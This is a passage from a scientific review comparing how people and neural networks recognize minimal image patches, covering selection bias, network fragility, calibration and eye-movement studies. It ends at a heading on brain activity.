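The conclusion mentions missing processes as well as missing features, and the claim about processes has the least support. The Weizmann Institute's *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project* page leaves open whether people extract the extra features in a single pass from the eye upward, or whether the brain also sends information back down. The researchers suspected that it does, and proposed that a quick first pass suggests "horse" and the brain then checks the patch for the parts a horse should have.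 None of the models in the comparison had a second stage like this, so the experiment can't show whether adding one would have closed the gap or whether better features in a single pass would have been enough.

The abstract of the 2016 paper calls the human features and processes "critical for recognition", which Funke and colleagues take to mean that recognition would be impossible without them. They object that networks recognize objects very well without these features. They also point out that people do badly on minimal patches chosen by testing a network, so the same reasoning would lead to the absurd conclusion that people lack features critical for recognition.

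The objection counts against the broad reading of the claim. So do the results of the 2016 models, which had an average precision of 0.84 on whole objects while supposedly lacking the critical features. But the abstract also supports a narrower reading, because it adds that the role of these features appears only at the minimal level, where each one is essential. On this reading, people need the features to recognize a minimal patch, but can recognize a whole photograph without them because it contains enough other clues. The experiment supports this narrower claim much better than the broad one.

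### Pairs selected by human performance

The selection of MIRCs biases the comparison between 0.71 and 0.14. The researchers kept about 62% of the MIRCs from the human search, choosing those with human recognition rates above 65% for the MIRC and below 20% for the sub-MIRC. The human gap therefore had to exceed 0.45 before they tested any model. The models' gap had no minimum and could be zero or negative.

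Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that two observers, A and B, are equally sensitive to small changes but rely on different features:

| Pair | A's rates for MIRC and sub-MIRC | B's rates for MIRC and sub-MIRC |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 90%, 10% | 90%, 80% |
| Horse | 80%, 10% | 70%, 60% |
| Plane | 90%, 80% | 90%, 10% |
| Car | 70%, 60% | 80%, 10% |

Over all four pairs, A and B have the same average gap, 0.43. If a researcher keeps only the pairs that meet the 65% and 20% limits for A, the boat and the horse remain. A then has a gap of 0.75 and B a gap of 0.10, so B looks insensitive to small changes. If the researcher selects by B's results instead, the plane and the car remain and the gaps swap.

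The 2016 comparison selected patches using human results only. The small gap for the models shows that their recognition didn't drop sharply at the patches where human recognition did, but it could still drop sharply at others. Two measurements at patches chosen for people can't establish whether a network's accuracy falls gradually or suddenly elsewhere, so they don't support Srivastava and colleagues' description of the 2016 result as a gradual drop in the networks' accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues then searched for sharp drops by testing the networks directly, and found them.

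Selection also makes the human gap look slightly larger than it is. With about 30 viewers per patch, a pair can meet the recognition limits by luck. If 60% of all people would recognize a MIRC, there is more than a one-in-four chance that over 65% of its 30 viewers will. If 25% would recognize the sub-MIRC, there is about a one-in-five chance that fewer than 20% of its viewers will. If both happen, a pair with a true gap of 0.35 enters the average as at least 0.45. New viewers of the same pairs would probably produce a gap somewhat below 0.71.

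This inflation is too small to explain the difference between people and models. Even without the 65% and 20% limits, the mean recognition gradient in the human search was 0.57.

Selection also can't explain why people agree with one another. If people differed from each other as much as A and B do, patches chosen by testing one group would produce only a small gap in another. But when the researchers split their viewers into two halves, the two halves' recognition rates were closely correlated. A new group of people would almost certainly show a large gap on these pairs, and the models showed a small one. This is good evidence that the models and people relied on different information, though it doesn't establish how sensitive either was to small changes in general.

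### Ten photographs and a grey background

The comparison used ten photographs, one for each class, so the result for horses comes from one horse seen from one angle. The roughly 160 pairs of MIRCs and sub-MIRCs don't make the sample much larger, because patches from one photograph often overlap and share the same features. For example, a model that misses the curve of the eagle's beak may do badly on several of the eagle's MIRCs. Ullman and colleagues accounted for this by treating the class as the unit in their statistical test. The difference between people and models was large enough to be significant with only ten classes, but that doesn't make these ten objects representative of everything people can recognize.

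The networks that had already learned from 1.2 million photographs had 1,000 categories, which included only seven of the ten classes. The evidence that large amounts of data didn't help therefore comes from seven photographs.

Even matching a photograph to a category can be difficult. When Funke and colleagues later paired the same photographs with the categories of ImageNet, the collection that such networks usually learn from, they found no sensible category for the eye and ten for the car, including "minivan", "convertible" and "taxicab". If a network divides its confidence among several of these, each category can get a low score even when the network's total confidence that a patch shows a car is fairly high. Funke and colleagues tried both adding up the confidences and treating each category separately. The two methods gave similar gaps, but they note that picking the categories is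 a matter of judgment.

The grey background may also have hurt the models trained on whole objects. Nearly all of their training pictures were full of detail, but in the test they had to classify a small patch in the middle of an empty field. The patch's border also adds four straight edges that don't belong to the object, and a model that counts edge directions, such as HOG with SVM, will count these too. Because a MIRC and its sub-MIRC have similar borders, the border could push their scores closer together and shrink the gap. People saw each patch enlarged, without the grey.

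Training on patches should remove most of this problem, because the models then learn from the same kind of picture they have to classify. Average precision rose tenfold after this training, so unfamiliar pictures probably explain much of the poor performance in the first test. The recognition gap hardly changed, which suggests that the grey background wasn't the main reason for it.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum attribute the small gap to the models' short list of possible answers, and they explain the tiny minimal patches of their own network the same way. A model that needs less information than people do may recognize the sub-MIRC as easily as the MIRC, so its accuracy may not drop until the patch is much smaller.

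They tested this idea on two of the ten photographs, the plane and the eagle, using their own network with ten classes. They estimated the positions of the human MIRCs from the pictures in the 2016 paper, then ran the network on each MIRC and on 49 slightly smaller crops of it. The network's confidence in the right class fell by 0.11 on average and by 0.3 at most, close to the 2016 result for models. However, they compared each MIRC with the best of its 49 crops, which makes a small drop more likely, while Ullman and colleagues had picked sub-MIRCs that people found especially hard. On minimal patches found by testing the network itself, the average drop was 0.64, even though they again used the best crop.

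This explanation doesn't fit all of the 2016 results. If the task had been too easy for the models, they should have recognized MIRCs well. But the models trained on whole objects did very badly, with an average precision of 0.07 at picking MIRCs out from 246,000 patches of other things. An easier task is a more plausible explanation for the models trained on patches, which recognized MIRCs much better and had to answer only one yes-or-no question about each patch.

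## Minimal patches found by searching on the network itself

The patches in the 2016 comparison were minimal for people. A patch is minimal only for a particular observer, so a fair comparison requires a separate search for each observer.

Between 2019 and 2023, four groups searched for minimal patches on the networks themselves. Three measured how far recognition fell at the patches they found, and all three found steep drops. The networks are now old, but the results change what we can conclude from the 2016 comparison.

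### Every square region of a photograph

Srivastava and colleagues picked 500 photographs at random from ten broad groups in ImageNet, such as dogs, boats and drinks. They tested the networks VGG-16, Inception and ResNet on these photographs. Each network scored 1,000 categories, and its answer counted as correct if the right category was among the five with the highest scores.

For each photograph, the researchers chose a region size and slid a square window of that size across the picture, one pixel at a time. At each position they resized the region to fit the network's input and noted whether the network got it right. This gave them a *correctness map*, a black-and-white image in which each pixel stands for one region. If the photograph is $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide, and the window is $S$ pixels across, the size of the window is

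$$P = \frac{S}{\min(h, w)}$$

A window with $P = 0.2$ is a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side.

They then looked for what they call *fragile recognition images*, regions where a tiny change flips the network's answer between right and wrong. A *shift* moves the window by one pixel, and a *shrink* makes it two pixels smaller in each direction. Shifts show up as differences between adjacent pixels of one correctness map, and shrinks as differences between the maps for two window sizes. A region where every possible shrink flips the answer (the strict rule) is the closest equivalent of a MIRC.

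ResNet had the most fragile regions. At $P = 0.2$, almost 8% of its regions flipped under at least one shrink, and 0.4% flipped under every shrink. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels has about 127,500 windows of this size, so roughly 510 would flip under every shrink, though many would overlap almost completely. By comparison, Ullman and colleagues tested people on only about 355 patches per photograph, across all sizes.

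At $P = 0.8$, almost 2% of regions still flipped under at least one shrink. In the same photograph, a window of this size is 300 pixels across, and a shrink removes 1.3% of its area. People stop recognizing an object this abruptly only when very little of it is visible.

About half of the flips went from wrong to right. For shrinks, this means the network misclassified a region but classified it correctly once the outermost pixels were removed. The monotonicity assumption therefore often fails for these networks, and a search that relied on it would miss patches they can recognize.

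Some of the flips may involve only a small change in the scores, because the right category can slip from fifth place to sixth. But the researchers also mapped the networks' confidence in the right category and often found sharp drops between regions one or two pixels apart. To rule out resizing as the cause, they used regions that were already 224 pixels across, VGG-16's input size, and got the same results.

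### Moving the object or moving the window

Researchers already knew that a network may change its answer when an object moves slightly within a picture. Fragile regions could have been just another case of this lack of *location invariance*, but they involve a different change to the image. An object moved across an empty background stays entirely in view, while moving a window across a photograph removes a row or column of pixels on one side and adds a new one on the other.

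Srivastava and colleagues separated the two with a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The network had *pooling* layers, which keep only the strongest response to each feature within an area. If that area is the whole picture, the feature's position no longer matters. The researchers enlarged the area step by step and measured both kinds of instability.

The researchers first shrank each picture to 12 by 12 pixels and moved it around on a black background. One-pixel moves changed the network's answer 75% of the time with small pooling areas and 10% of the time with the largest, mostly near the border of the background. They then did the same with 12-pixel windows cut from the pictures. Larger pooling areas reduced the number of fragile regions by only about 10%, and about 65% of the regions were still fragile.

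This makes sense because pooling discards the position of a feature, but a new feature at the edge of the window can still produce the strongest response. The experiment exaggerates the effect, because moving a 12-pixel window by one pixel replaces a twelfth of its content, while the same shift in a window 300 pixels across replaces a third of one percent.

Later work on other networks supports the distinction. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested a network called AFC, whose design guarantees the same output when an image shifts *cyclically*, with the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappearing on the other. They shifted images as a slight turn of the camera would, so that new content came in. To see whether this changed the network's internal description of an image, they used that description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For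 about a tenth of the images, at least one single-pixel shift led to a different match.

The same split appears in vision transformers, which cut an image into fixed squares and are even more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, redesigned a small transformer so that 99.2% of images kept their label after a random cyclic shift, up from 83.7%, with no loss of accuracy. The new design was also more robust to realistic shifts than similar networks, but the 99.2% figure is for cyclic shifts.

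### The same regions shown to people

Srivastava and colleagues also ran the 2016 comparison in reverse. They took 40 pairs of regions in which shrinking had made a network fail, and showed the two versions to separate groups of 20 people online. The network's confidence differed by an average of 56 percentage points between the versions, while people's success rates differed by 14.5 points.

These figures almost exactly reverse the 2016 gaps of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for models. This is consistent with people and models both being sensitive to small changes but relying on different features.

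Part of the human difference may be noise. If 70% of people would recognize both versions of a region, two groups of 20 would differ by about 12 points on average by chance alone. So if the 14.5 points are an average of absolute differences, the true difference could be close to zero.

On the other hand, people had an easier task, because they chose from ten group labels, such as "dog" or "boat", while the network chose from 1,000 categories. A person could miss the detail that separates one kind of dog from another and still answer correctly. If people had named the objects in their own words, they would probably have done worse on both versions, and the difference between the versions might have been larger.

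The researchers also compared the locations of people's and the network's minimal patches in six of the photographs from the 2016 experiment. At matching sizes, people had 5.3 minimal patches per photograph and the network had 13.4. The human patches were centered on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head and wing. Many of the network's patches contained mostly background, which networks can learn to use because certain objects tend to appear in certain surroundings.

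The two sets of locations overlapped by less than 6% in every photograph. To measure overlap, Srivastava and colleagues divided the number of locations in both maps by the number in at least one. This measure is strict. With 5.3 locations in the human map and 13.4 in the network's, the overlap can't exceed about 40% even if every human location is also a network location. A network patch one pixel away from a human one counts as a miss. The human search also tried only corner crops, so it never tested most of the positions that the network's search covered. The difference between an eagle's head and a piece of sky is better evidence that people and the network used different information.

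### The human procedure with BagNet-33

The steps in this search were much smaller than those in the human experiment, so a network might still show no sharp drop under the human procedure. Funke and colleagues tested this in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. They reduced patches in the same five ways as the 2016 team and used the same 50% criterion.

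They chose BagNet-33 because it can classify very small images. It is a version of ResNet-50 in which most of the 3-by-3 windows between layers are only 1 by 1, so a unit in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 33 by 33 pixels. In effect, the network measures the evidence for each class in every such square and then pools it, regardless of how the squares are arranged. BagNet-33 can take a patch of 33 by 33 pixels as it is, whereas standard networks need small patches enlarged.

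Each picture started at 224 pixels across. The widths along the search are roughly

$$224 \to 179 \to 143 \to 115 \to 92 \to 73 \to 59 \to 47 \to 38 \to 33$$

The last step is shorter because 80% of 38 is below the network's minimum. The greedy search followed the best descendant at each step until every descendant scored below 0.5.

Several crops often had a confidence that the computer rounded to 1, so Funke and colleagues ranked them by *log-odds* instead. If $p$ is the confidence in the right class $c$, and $f_i$ is the score for class $i$, then

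$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = f_c - \log\sum_{i \ne c} e^{f_i}$$

Log-odds have no upper limit, so they still distinguish between crops when the confidence is practically 1.

The average recognition gap on the 2016 photographs was 0.99 ± 0.01. For the glasses, confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step. The gap was this large even though Funke and colleagues subtracted the confidence for the best sub-MIRC, the least damaging reduction. Ullman and colleagues had used the worst one to calculate their recognition gradient.

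But the 0.99 is an average over only three patches, each from a different photograph. BagNet-33 reached a confidence of 0.5 on only three of the nine photographs that had a suitable category, so the search couldn't start on the other six. A second result deserves more weight. The researchers also ran the search on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, of which about 60% qualified, and again found a large gap.

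BagNet-33 is also unusual because, unlike ordinary networks and people, it can't use the arrangement of parts more than 33 pixels apart. The result shows that a network can have a sharp drop under the human procedure, but the drop might be larger or smaller in other networks.

### A separate network for every patch size

A network trained only on whole pictures may fail on small patches. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum avoided this problem by training 16 networks, one for each patch size from 32 pixels (the whole picture) down to 2. Each network scored all the patches of its size in a picture and classified the picture by the highest score. Each network therefore had to learn both which patch was most informative and what that patch showed.

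The researchers started with CIFAR-10, in which eight of the ten classes form similar pairs, such as cars and trucks. For small patches, the networks often came to predict only one class of a pair, because a wheel looks the same on a car and a truck. The researchers then assembled a set of ten classes with fewer lookalikes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, frog, fish, tree, person and insect. They used 25,000 greyscale pictures for training and 5,000 for testing.

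They also had to change how they measured confidence, because softmax can give even a nearly blank patch a high one. They replaced the scores for the wrong classes with typical values:

$$c(p) = \frac{e^{s(p)}}{e^{s(p)} + \sum_i e^{m_i}}$$

Here $s(p)$ is the patch's score for the right class, and $m_i$ is the highest score that wrong class $i$ typically reaches anywhere in a picture. Suppose a patch of sky scores 1 for airplane and −3 for each of the other nine classes. Ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 0.86. If $m_i$ is 2 for every wrong class, the adjusted confidence is 0.04.

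The average drop of 0.64 at the networks' own minimal patches, mentioned earlier, is a drop in this adjusted confidence.

They also followed the best patch in each picture as patch size decreased two pixels at a time. If confidence fell evenly from 1 to 0 over the 15 steps, each step would lower it by about 0.07. In 3,492 of the 5,000 pictures, a single step lowered it by more than 0.5. Average accuracy over all the pictures still declined smoothly, because the sharp drop came at different sizes in different pictures. A smooth average therefore can't show that a network's recognition of any one picture declines smoothly.

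One weakness is that each patch size had its own network. When confidence falls between a 14-pixel patch and a 12-pixel patch, differences between the two networks may cause some of the drop. The loss of pixels can't explain all of it, because cropping two pixels removes a larger share of a small patch, yet the biggest drops in each picture tended to be larger when they happened at larger patch sizes.

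Fonaryov and Lindenbaum blame the short list of classes for the small drop on human-selected patches. Their trouble with cars and trucks supports the general idea, since a wheel is enough to recognize a car only if there are no trucks on the list. But a sharp drop at a network's own patches doesn't require a short list, since the networks that Srivastava and colleagues and Funke and colleagues tested had 1,000 categories and also showed sharp drops. If networks and people rely on different features, we should expect a small drop at human-selected patches however long the list is.

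### Sketches and the size of the receptive field

Farahat and colleagues used the search for a different purpose, to find out whether convolutional networks use the arrangement of an object's parts or just collect local details such as fur and stripes. They built five networks whose last-layer units had receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels across, for pictures 224 pixels across. They trained each network on 75,471 sketches in 125 classes, on 37,322 photographs of animals in 50 classes, and on ImageNet.

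The search followed every corner crop that a network still classified correctly and recorded how many steps down it could go. Networks with larger receptive fields recognized smaller patches. The difference was greatest for sketches and smallest for the animal photographs. A small patch of stripes may be enough to identify a photographed zebra, but a sketch has no texture, so the network has to combine lines.

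A second experiment helps explain why a network with a wider view needs less of the picture. The researchers took the networks with small receptive fields, kept their weights fixed, and trained a second network on top to combine the features from across the picture. The combined networks recognized smaller patches than the original ones. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the features before training the second network, the minimal patches stayed large. The second network had the same layers in both cases, so the improvement came from using the arrangement of the features.

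Enlarging every patch to 224 pixels also favored networks with large receptive fields. If a patch is a quarter as wide as the original picture, enlarging it makes everything in it four times as wide, so a receptive field of 11 pixels covers less than three pixels of the original. This probably explains some of the difference between the networks.

The patches were easier to interpret than the background regions in the 2019 study. For the network with the largest receptive field, the researchers sorted the minimal patches from sketches of horses into five groups by how similarly the network responded to them. The most typical patches in some groups showed hair, side views of the head, or legs. The less typical patches may be less clear.

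Farahat and colleagues found that in many animal photographs, the search went ten levels deep. Ten crops, each keeping 75% of the width, leave a patch about 13 pixels across, or 0.3% of the picture. They explain that these photographs belonged to the classes that the networks usually output for patches they couldn't identify. If a network outputs "cow" for any patch it can't identify, every scrap of a cow photograph will count as recognized, and the minimal patch will be meaningless. Researchers can catch this by running the network on patches of other things and counting how often it gives the same answer.

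### Why a network's gap can be so large

A gap of 0.99 for a network and a gap of 0.71 for people look comparable, but they measure different things.

The network's gap is positive by definition, because confidence has to cross 0.5 between a MIRC and its sub-MIRCs, but the gap could be tiny.

The size of the gap also depends on *calibration*, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated network gives with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are right. Deep networks tend to be overconfident. A common way to correct this is to divide all the scores by a constant $T$, the *temperature*, before applying softmax. With only two classes, the confidence in the first is then

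$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f_1 - f_2)/T}}$$

Suppose the log-odds, $f_1 - f_2$, are +3 for a MIRC and −3 for its sub-MIRC:

| Temperature | Confidence for the MIRC | Confidence for the sub-MIRC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.46 |

Changing the temperature halves the gap, but the network gives the same answers, has the same MIRCs at a criterion of 0.5, and uses the same features. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much the network relies on the missing piece.

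Overconfidence may not explain all of the drops. For the glasses, the log-odds fell from about +9.2 to −8.5. With only two classes, a temperature of 3 would still leave a gap of 0.90 between the two confidences, and a temperature of about 9 would reduce it to 0.46. With 1,000 classes the figures would differ, because a higher temperature also gives more weight to hundreds of unlikely classes. Still, Funke and colleagues name overconfidence as one reason why only three of the nine photographs qualified. If a network gives nearly all its confidence to one class, its confidence in any given class will usually be close to 1 or 0, and will jump from one to the other when its answer changes to or from that class.

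A human recognition rate also combines the answers of about 30 viewers, while a confidence is one network's response to one patch. If we counted only whether a single network or a single person recognized each patch, the MIRC would score 1 and the sub-MIRC 0, so the gap would be 1 by definition.

The human gap is informative because many people fail at the same point. To get an equivalent for machines, researchers could train 30 networks separately, find minimal patches by testing half of them, and measure the gap on the other half. If the second half failed at the same patches, the networks would share the features that matter there, as people seem to. Otherwise, the sharp drops would be specific to individual networks. None of the four studies did this, so they show that single networks have sharp drops but not that networks in general have them at the same patches.

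### Flips without a missing feature

A network's failure to recognize a patch is weaker evidence of a missing feature than people's failure is, because a tiny change to the image can also alter how the network processes the rest of it.

*Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows this directly in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Many of these models divide an image into tiles or a grid, in a layout that depends on the image's size. The researchers changed the height or width of images by one pixel. Averaged over seven models, answers flipped between right and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often when the change also switched the layout. The researchers then switched only the layout and kept the image the same, which flipped more answers than changing the image did.

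They then examined 300 errors caused by a switch in layout. In 59% of them, the information was still available to the model, which could read out the complete answer from the image when told what to read. For example, one model got a question about a name and number in a photograph wrong, but could read the number once it was told where to look.

The study tested nearly whole images, so it doesn't measure how often this happens with minimal patches. But the effect means that the pixels cut from a network's MIRC to make its sub-MIRC may not contain any feature the network depends on. The cut may only have shifted the rest of the picture relative to the grid.

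Newer classifiers still change their labels when a picture shifts slightly, but less often than the older ones. Shifman and Weiss tested networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, always keeping the object fully in view. A one-pixel shift in at least one direction changed ResNet-50's label for 13.6% of the pictures. The figure was 6.6% for DINOv2, a later network trained on a much larger collection.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash (both now outdated), on 560 images. For 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini, at least one sideways shift of up to 16 pixels changed the answer. In an example from a smaller open model, asked whether a picture showed two butterflies, the probability of "yes" swung widely from one shift to the next rather than staying near 0.5, where a small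 change would be enough to flip the answer.

### The 2016 claim after the machine searches

The results from the different searches fit together once we sort them by whose failures selected the patches:

| Patches selected by testing | Average drop for people | Average drop for models | How the researchers measured the models' drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.14 | Share of patches above a threshold |
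| People (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, two photographs) | – | 0.11 | Confidence, best sub-patch |
| A network (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.145 | 0.56 | Confidence, slightly changed region |
| A network (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum) | – | 0.64 | Confidence, best sub-patch |
| A network (Funke and colleagues) | – | 0.99 | Confidence, best sub-patch |

People and these networks depend on different information, which is the part of the 2016 claim that survives. The models' recognition barely changed at the patches where people's fell sharply. The reverse test strengthens the 2016 case because it found the opposite pattern at the patches where a network's recognition fell sharply, with people's barely changing. Poor calibration can't explain this difference, because it doesn't depend on the exact size of any gap.

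Machines do show a sharp drop in recognition. Networks can stop recognizing an object after a smaller change than any in the human experiment, and in much larger regions. If anything, the networks in these studies were too sensitive to small changes, and many of their failures occurred where a person would see no difference.

Srivastava and colleagues reasonably treat the networks' extra fragility as a defect, because a classifier that correctly labels a dog shouldn't change its label because of a strip of grass. It is harder to say whether the drop in human recognition is a defect or a strength. To decide, we would need to know what people get from a MIRC that they can't get from its sub-MIRC, and we can't learn that from recognition rates alone.

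## How people recognize a minimal image

Comparing a MIRC with its sub-MIRC shows which part of the image mattered to people, but not how they used it. The visual system might detect the tip of a boat directly, as it detects an edge. Ullman and colleagues suspected that it instead first guesses "boat" and then looks for a tip where a boat should have one. Researchers, most of them working with Ullman, have investigated this by asking people what they see inside a patch, varying how long they can look, tracking their eyes and recording their brain activity.

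### The parts people see inside a patch

People who recognize a minimal image can also point out its parts. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues had 30 people label what they saw inside MIRCs. In a patch from the photograph of the suit, for example, people can find the tie, the shirt and the jacket. The researchers call this ability *internal interpretation*.

In *Full interpretation of minimal images*, Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017) collected more of these labels online and found that people consistently identified about eight parts per patch. In a patch of a horse's head, they labeled the ear, the eye, the mouth and the line of the mane, among others. The eye may be only one or two pixels, too small to look like an eye by itself, so people must be identifying it by its place in the head.

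Given unlimited time, people who recognized a minimal image could also interpret it by labeling its parts. Ben-Yosef and colleagues propose that all the parts people can label also help them recognize the object, since a minimal patch contains nothing superfluous. But recognizing the object could also help people label its parts. Someone who has recognized a horse's head knows that the ear belongs at the top, and could label a faint smudge there as an ear without having needed it to recognize the horse.

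### A model that finds the parts

Ben-Yosef and colleagues wrote a program that labels the parts of a minimal image. It starts with a patch and a proposed class $C$, such as "horse's head". For each class it has learned a structure

$$S_C = \langle P_C, R_C \rangle$$

where $P_C$ is the set of parts and $R_C$ is the set of relations between them. A part can be a point (the horse's eye), a contour (the edge of a tie) or a region (the knot of the tie). A relation might be that part 5 lies inside part 7. Properties of a single part, such as the straightness of a contour, also count as relations.

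The program learns the structure from patches in which people have marked the parts, and from patches of other things. To make the second group difficult, the researchers ran the program on a large collection of other pictures, added the patches it scored highest to the training set and trained it again. The program therefore had to learn to tell a horse's head from things that resemble one.

Given a new patch, the program detects edges, joins them into contours and finds several candidates for each part. It then tries different combinations of candidates and computes the relations within each one. A *random forest*, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, scores how well those relations match the learned structure. The program takes the combination with the highest score as its interpretation.

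This search is practical because the patches are small. With eight parts and three candidates for each, there are $3^8$ = 6,561 combinations. A whole object with 30 parts would have about 200 trillion.

In a shorter paper, *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017), the same team tested the program on hundreds of new patches, including 480 horse heads. They compared its labels with human ones using the Jaccard index, which divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover:

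$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

| Labels compared with a person's | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Program with basic relations (location and appearance) | 0.48 |
| Program with the extended set of relations | 0.62 |
| Another person's | 0.78 |

Two regions of equal size share 65% of their area at an index of 0.48, 77% at 0.62, and 88% at 0.78. The extended set of relations included whether two contours are parallel, whether one continues smoothly into the other, and whether a point lies inside a region. Adding these relations closed nearly half the gap between the program and people.

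The program received the right class at the start, so these scores measure how well it labels a horse's head, not how well it recognizes one.

### How a missing relation could stop recognition

The researchers found many of the extra relations by comparing MIRCs with their sub-MIRCs. In one pair, the sub-MIRC had lost the left edge of the tie, and in another, two contours of the horse's muzzle no longer met. If at least three other pairs showed the same difference, the researchers added the missing part or relation to the program and trained it again. They kept the addition if it raised average precision by 1% or more.

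This suggests an explanation for the sharp drop in human recognition. A viewer gets a rough first impression of a horse's head and then checks it against the expected parts. The parts fit in the MIRC, but in the sub-MIRC the contours of the muzzle don't meet, so the viewer rejects the impression. The same check would explain why people make few false detections, because a patch of rock that looks vaguely like a horse's head will also lack the right parts.

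The model's ability to tell MIRCs from sub-MIRCs is weak evidence for this explanation. The researchers picked relations that were present in patches people recognized and absent from patches they didn't, so a model that uses those relations will tend to separate the same patches. The 1% rule reduces this problem somewhat, because each relation also had to help with pictures of other things.

A more convincing test is to remove a relation from a patch and see whether people still recognize it. Ben-Yosef and colleagues recolored up to four pixels of a patch to match their neighbors, so that the horse's eye was no longer a dark point. They also turned patches of the bike into sketches and changed how straight its tubes were. For many of the relations they tested, significantly fewer people recognized the changed patch.

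So people rely on details like the dark point of the eye, but the test can't show that they use these details to check an earlier guess. A system that added up evidence for "horse" in one pass, and gave a lot of weight to a dark dot in the right place, would also do worse without the dot.

### Recognition that takes seconds

Checking a guess should take extra time, and people are slow to recognize minimal images. Benoni, Harari and Ullman tested 445 students, of whom 332 saw one MIRC from each of the ten photographs. Each student had the same viewing time for all ten patches. In half the timed conditions, a scrambled version of the patch followed as a mask.

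| Viewing time | Recognized, with mask | Recognized, without mask |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | 18% | 45% |
| 500 milliseconds | 45% | 48% |
| 1 second | 50% | 59% |
| 2 seconds | 60% | 59% |
| Unlimited | – | 69% |

With a mask, whole objects reached 73% after 50 milliseconds and 99% after 200.

A patch can take a long time to recognize even when people nearly always recognize it eventually. The students also saw patches slightly larger than MIRCs, from one step earlier in the search, and recognized 93% of them with unlimited time but only 34% in 200 milliseconds with a mask. The difficulty of MIRCs therefore may not fully explain why people need time to recognize them, although nearly a third of answers for MIRCs were wrong or missing even with unlimited time.

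The averages don't show how much recognition varied between patches. With a mask, 86% of students recognized the car after half a second, but only 14% recognized the ship. With unlimited time, 54% recognized the ship.

Benoni and Harari think the extra time goes into checking internal parts against a stored model of the object. They call this *top-down* processing, because knowledge of the object guides the analysis of the picture. They reach this conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations.

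The researchers consider it unlikely that people need to look at several places in turn to recognize a minimal image, because the patches were small and in the center of view. They also told the students to keep looking at a cross in the middle.

Another is *evidence accumulation*, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. A simple version is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v + \varepsilon_t$$

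where $x_t$ is the total so far, $v$ is the strength of the evidence and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. If $v$ is half as large, reaching the threshold takes about twice as long, so a patch with few clues should take longer than a whole object.

Benoni and Harari object to accumulation models because the picture doesn't change while people look at it, and because people choose from thousands of names rather than two. Neither objection seems decisive. The noise could come from brain cells, and Benoni and Harari acknowledge that researchers have already applied such models to still pictures. The brain could also keep a separate total of evidence for each likely object. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) lists accumulation, feedback in the brain, and looking at one part after another as possible reasons why people need extra time to recognize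 upside-down or tilted objects.

### The moving eye

Even when people stare at one point, their eyes drift slowly. Between drifts, the eyes make fast jumps called *saccades*. Rucci and colleagues (2025) note that cells in the retina respond most strongly to changes in light, and that vision tends to fade when an image stays fixed on the retina. Seeing therefore requires some movement. How much movement helps people see detail depends on the conditions. Nghiem, Witten and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fixational eye movements as active sensation for high visual acuity* by comparing a model with people's performance on an acuity test.

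Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021), in *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, tested whether people need eye movements to recognize MIRCs. Twenty people who could move their eyes freely for three seconds recognized 80% of MIRCs and 24% of sub-MIRCs. In a pilot experiment, five others had to keep looking at a cross in the middle of the MIRC and recognized 32%. For another five, the screen moved the MIRC along with the eye so that it stayed in the same place on the retina, and they recognized 30%.

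These are large drops, but only five people took part in each condition. Fading could explain the result for the stabilized image. The pilot included only MIRCs, so it can't show whether people would have had the same trouble with whole objects.

The 32% also conflicts with the earlier study, in which Benoni and Harari's students were given the same instruction to look at a cross but recognized about 60% of MIRCs in two seconds. Benoni and Harari don't report tracking the students' eyes, so the students may have looked around anyway. If they did, the argument against eye movements is much weaker; otherwise, keeping the eyes on a cross can't reduce recognition as much as the pilot suggests.

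In the main experiment, Gruber and colleagues estimated what the eye sent to the brain. They recorded each person's eye movements and ran a simulated retina of 400 by 400 cells along the same path across the picture. If $g(t)$ is the average brightness of the small area that a cell covers at time $t$, the cell's response is $g$ filtered through

$$h(t) = \frac{t^3}{T_1^4}e^{-t/T_1} - 0.8\,\frac{t^3}{T_2^4}e^{-t/T_2}$$

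with $T_1$ = 5 and $T_2$ = 15 milliseconds. The slower second term cancels 80% of the response to steady light, so the cell responds mainly when the eye moves across an edge.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from these responses whether the person had recognized the object. Its accuracy reached 81%, compared with 50% for guessing, when it used the fourth fixation, the pause between two saccades that came about 2.5 seconds into the trial. The classifier did no better than guessing when it used only eye speed, or when it used responses simulated by combining one trial's eye movements with another trial's picture. Its predictions therefore depended on how the person's eye moved over the patch shown in that trial.

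The 81% is probably an overestimate, because it is the best result Gruber and colleagues got from trying each fixation separately with three types of classifier. When they summarized the simulated responses differently, accuracy was 61% for the first fixation and 56% for the fourth.

It is also unclear whether the eye movements caused recognition or followed from it. Many people may already have recognized the object by 2.5 seconds, and this might have changed how they looked at it. Many had also seen another version of the same picture. The first-time recognition rates account for only about 104 of the 251 trials with recognition, so memory could have helped the viewer in the other 147 or so.

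### Activity in the brain

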